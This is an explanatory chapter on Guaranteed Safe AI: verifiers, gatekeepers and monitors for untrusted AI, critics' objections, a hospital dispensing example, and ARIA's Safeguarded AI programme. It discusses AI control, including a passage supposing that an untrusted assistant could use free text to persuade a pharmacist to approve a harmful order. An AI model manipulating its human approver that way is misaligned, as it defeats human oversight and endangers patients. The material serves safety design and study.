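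### Guaranteed Safe AI

Aircraft software and medicine cabinets have narrow tasks. Some researchers want the same kind of argument for AI that can do almost anything. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which states the effects that are acceptable;
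- a *verifier*, which checks that the AI's output meets the specification according to the world model.

A typical design works in four steps:

1. An untrusted AI proposes an action, a plan or a program.
2. The verifier tries to establish that the proposal meets the specification.
3. A *gatekeeper* lets the proposal take effect only if the verifier succeeds.
4. A monitor compares what happens with the world model, and hands control to a simpler backup system if the two diverge.

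The AI can be arbitrarily complicated, because nobody has to analyse its internal workings. The guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of harm. The hospital's cabinet lock is a small gatekeeper for whatever P and C propose.

The most ambitious version is Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023), which argued that building AI to provably satisfy human requirements would soon be feasible and was the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence.

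#### The critics' case

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) distinguishes four levels: the properties people care about, the specification, the implementation and reality. Each gap between them is hard to close. In his view, Guaranteed Safe AI leaves the problem unsolved and has "just moved it around a bit", because its supporters must now show that the world model matches the real world. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or would not.

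Dickson makes a longer case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Removing all of that risk would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

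He expects five limits in the near term:

- Proofs will cover approximations of the physical world, and not the world itself.
- The most serious threats, such as new viruses and misinformation, are too complex to model.
- Nobody will have enough data about the starting conditions.
- AI will not help much with modelling until it is far beyond human level.
- A proof about a machine is worth little unless someone inspects the machine to confirm that it is the one in the proof.

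On complexity, he notes that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. On data, he cites a Google project that mapped one-millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would need 1.4 million petabytes.

Hatfield-Dodds adds that a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, are far beyond what verification tools can handle.

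#### The replies

Supporters answer that a world model need only over-approximate the world, not describe it exactly. For example, it might specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. They add that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs lets people inspect those assumptions. They accept that the method suits power grids and supply chains much better than chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safe conversation.

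Omohundro replied to Dickson in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He agreed with most of the specific points but concluded instead that engineers should design systems so that people *can* verify them. He focuses on protecting infrastructure, including software, cryptography and the hardware that runs AI.

Another reply was that Dickson had attacked a stronger proposal than the real one. A machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens needs only a list of sequences and a lock, not a simulation of the human body. This reply is right about that machine, but Dickson's objection still applies to any claim that a *new* sequence is harmless.

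It is harder to answer the critics' further objection that supporters cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the method is feasible, but cite general AI to argue that it is necessary. A proof about a power grid is not evidence that anyone can prove an open-ended assistant safe. This objection applies to Tegmark and Omohundro's claim about general AI, but not to the supporters' narrower claim that many separate guarantees could protect the systems society depends on.

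### Testing the arguments on the hospital

How far the difficulty moves into the world model depends on the claim. The hospital might want to prove any of these:

| Claim | What the world model must contain | Can the hospital prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| D never dispenses a high-risk order without H's approval | The lock, the screen and the approval record | Yes, whatever P and C do |
| H reviews every dangerous medicine | The same, and a rule that identifies dangerous medicines | Yes, if every medicine that might be dangerous goes to H |
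| The system never gives a patient a harmful medicine | Every patient's body, history and other medicines | Only if it dispenses nothing |

The critics' objection has little force against the approval claim, because the world model is small enough for engineers to inspect completely. Moving the difficulty was also worthwhile, because people now have to examine one lock and one screen instead of a language model. The proofs about Signal's messaging software provide the same benefit on a larger scale, since people only have to check the definitions.

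Over-approximation makes the claim about dangerous medicines provable, but it is useful only if the system can still do its job under the conservative model. If the hospital sends H every medicine that could ever be dangerous, H may have 400 orders a day instead of 50 and approve them without reading. The formula would still hold, but patients would be no safer.

The critics are right about the harm claim. Any medicine could harm some patient, perhaps through an unrecorded allergy, so a sound over-approximation has to rule out every medicine. *Dangerous* is also hard to define. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that safety is less well defined for clinicians who receive treatment recommendations than for robots, and depends on the context. A drug that might damage the kidneys can be the right choice for a patient who would otherwise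 die of an infection.

#### Threat modelling and tools

Threat modelling, the alternative Hatfield-Dodds prefers, would reveal some of the hospital's faults sooner than a proof would. Asking "what if D gives this to the wrong patient?" takes a minute and exposes the same gap as the mutation check. But no one would find a 97-step deadlock by asking such questions, so the hospital needs both methods.

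He also objects to proposals to build AI tools instead of agents, because anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer. In the hospital, a programmer might connect P, which was meant only to suggest orders, directly to the pharmacy's software. A policy that "P only advises" would immediately fail. The approval proof would still hold as long as the lock was the only way into the cabinet, because the proof doesn't depend on P's purpose.

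#### Harm to other systems

One participant in the discussion of Dickson's post described a problem that exists even in pure software. A programmer can prove that a program behaves as specified, but to specify that its innocent-looking messages never trigger a bug in some old database elsewhere on the internet, the programmer would have to know about the bug.

D could have this problem when it reorders stock. Each request could be valid, but an unusual sequence of them could crash the wholesaler's server and leave three other hospitals without insulin. The hospital can reduce the risk by limiting D to a few fixed kinds of request at a fixed rate. The hospital cannot write "D harms no other system" as a formula, because it does not know what would harm those systems. Omohundro proposes verifying the infrastructure as well, but this would help only after the wholesaler replaced its server with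 a verified one.

#### What C can tell H

A gatekeeper that checks actions may also miss influence through words. If C writes free text, it could persuade H to approve a bad order, and the lock would open as specified. Supporters suggest limiting how much information an AI's choice of answer can convey. If only one answer meets the specification, the AI can give it or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit.

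The hospital could use a weaker form of this idea and let C choose from 16 standard reports, which convey at most four bits per order. This would prevent C from writing a persuasive paragraph, but C could still choose the wrong report, and H would lose the explanation of an unusual clash. Pharmacists should therefore test whether the restriction does more good than harm.

#### Whether the proof is about this cabinet

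Dickson is right that someone has to confirm that the installed machine is the one in the proof. Ammann's thesis treats this as an open problem, but it is manageable for the cabinet. A program can compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the installed code with that of the proved code, and an engineer can look for a wire that bypasses the lock. The hospital cannot inspect a language model that runs on a supplier's servers, but the approval proof does not depend on any assumptions about the model.

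#### Whether AI would help in time

Dickson accepted that AI would get better at proving theorems, but expected it to help little with modelling until superhuman AI arrived. Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that those experts were right, and perhaps too cautious.

Given the source code and a model checker, an AI agent can now write accurate models of existing software, which Dickson's forecast did not allow for. No comparable result exists for modelling patients, where the obstacle is missing knowledge more than missing labour. For example, an AI cannot deduce an unrecorded allergy from the hospital's files.

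### A research programme changes course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been testing these ideas since 2024 in a programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could deliver economic value under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

In November 2025 the programme stopped its machine-learning strand shortly before applications for the next phase closed. Dalrymple, then its director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have the abilities he had planned to pay specialists to develop. The programme would instead widen its mathematical toolkit, which had focused on controlling physical systems, to cover software, hardware and "auditable multi-agent systems".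 His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between critical systems, such as power grids and air traffic control.

In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann, who now directs the programme, completes the change. The programme moved the £18 million earmarked for machine learning into tools. It also gave up hope of a timely international agreement on gatekeepers, which Ammann judges less likely than before, and turned to making society more resilient. The first applications are in cybersecurity. Energy, transport and medical devices are to follow as the tools mature.

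The programme attributes this change to faster AI progress than planned and a lower likelihood of international agreement, not to its critics' arguments. It still aims to model physical systems and put limits on the probability of harm, but it has started in an area where the critics already thought formal methods worked. Dickson recommended more verification of code, and Hatfield-Dodds described himself as broadly a fan of using AI to build verified software.

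The thesis also comes close to agreeing with the critics about what remains difficult. As proofs grow, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and Ammann wants tools that help people examine both, for instance by showing them edge cases and counterexamples. She also asks how the people a specification affects should help choose its acceptable risks. For the hospital, this would mean asking patients as well as pharmacists how long a painkiller may wait for a second check.

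One example of a specification in the thesis is a limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. This baseline suits a power station that can shut down safely, but it suits a hospital less well. If the system does nothing, a patient with sepsis gets no antibiotic, so almost any dispensing would look good by comparison. The hospital should compare the system with what its pharmacists achieve without it.

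#### Securing what AI runs on

Some of the programme's money now goes to the software that AI systems run on. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project to build language-model serving software with machine-checked guarantees. Such software handles queries from many customers on the same processors, so a fault could interrupt the service or expose one customer's data to another.

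A hospital whose C runs on a shared server would benefit in both ways. Its patients' notes would be less likely to reach a stranger, and the model's assumption that C answers within a minute would be more likely to hold, though C's verdicts would be no more accurate.

Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving examined this narrower use in their June 2026 survey of formal-methods experts. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), they asked whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. An expert could answer yes and still agree with Dickson about viruses and chatbots.

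*Expert Survey* (2025) is an earlier survey covering AI reliability and security research as a whole. Specialists scored research approaches by multiplying importance by tractability, for a maximum of 25. Forecasting AI's capabilities ranked first, and six of the ten most promising approaches were about better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Practical evaluation and monitoring generally scored above theoretical work, and research on interactions between several agents consistently ranked high.

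These scores reflect what the specialists thought was feasible in early 2025, before AI made large proofs much easier to produce, so formal verification might score higher now. Easier proofs would not change the scores for evaluation, because a hospital has to test C to find out how often it misses a dangerous order.
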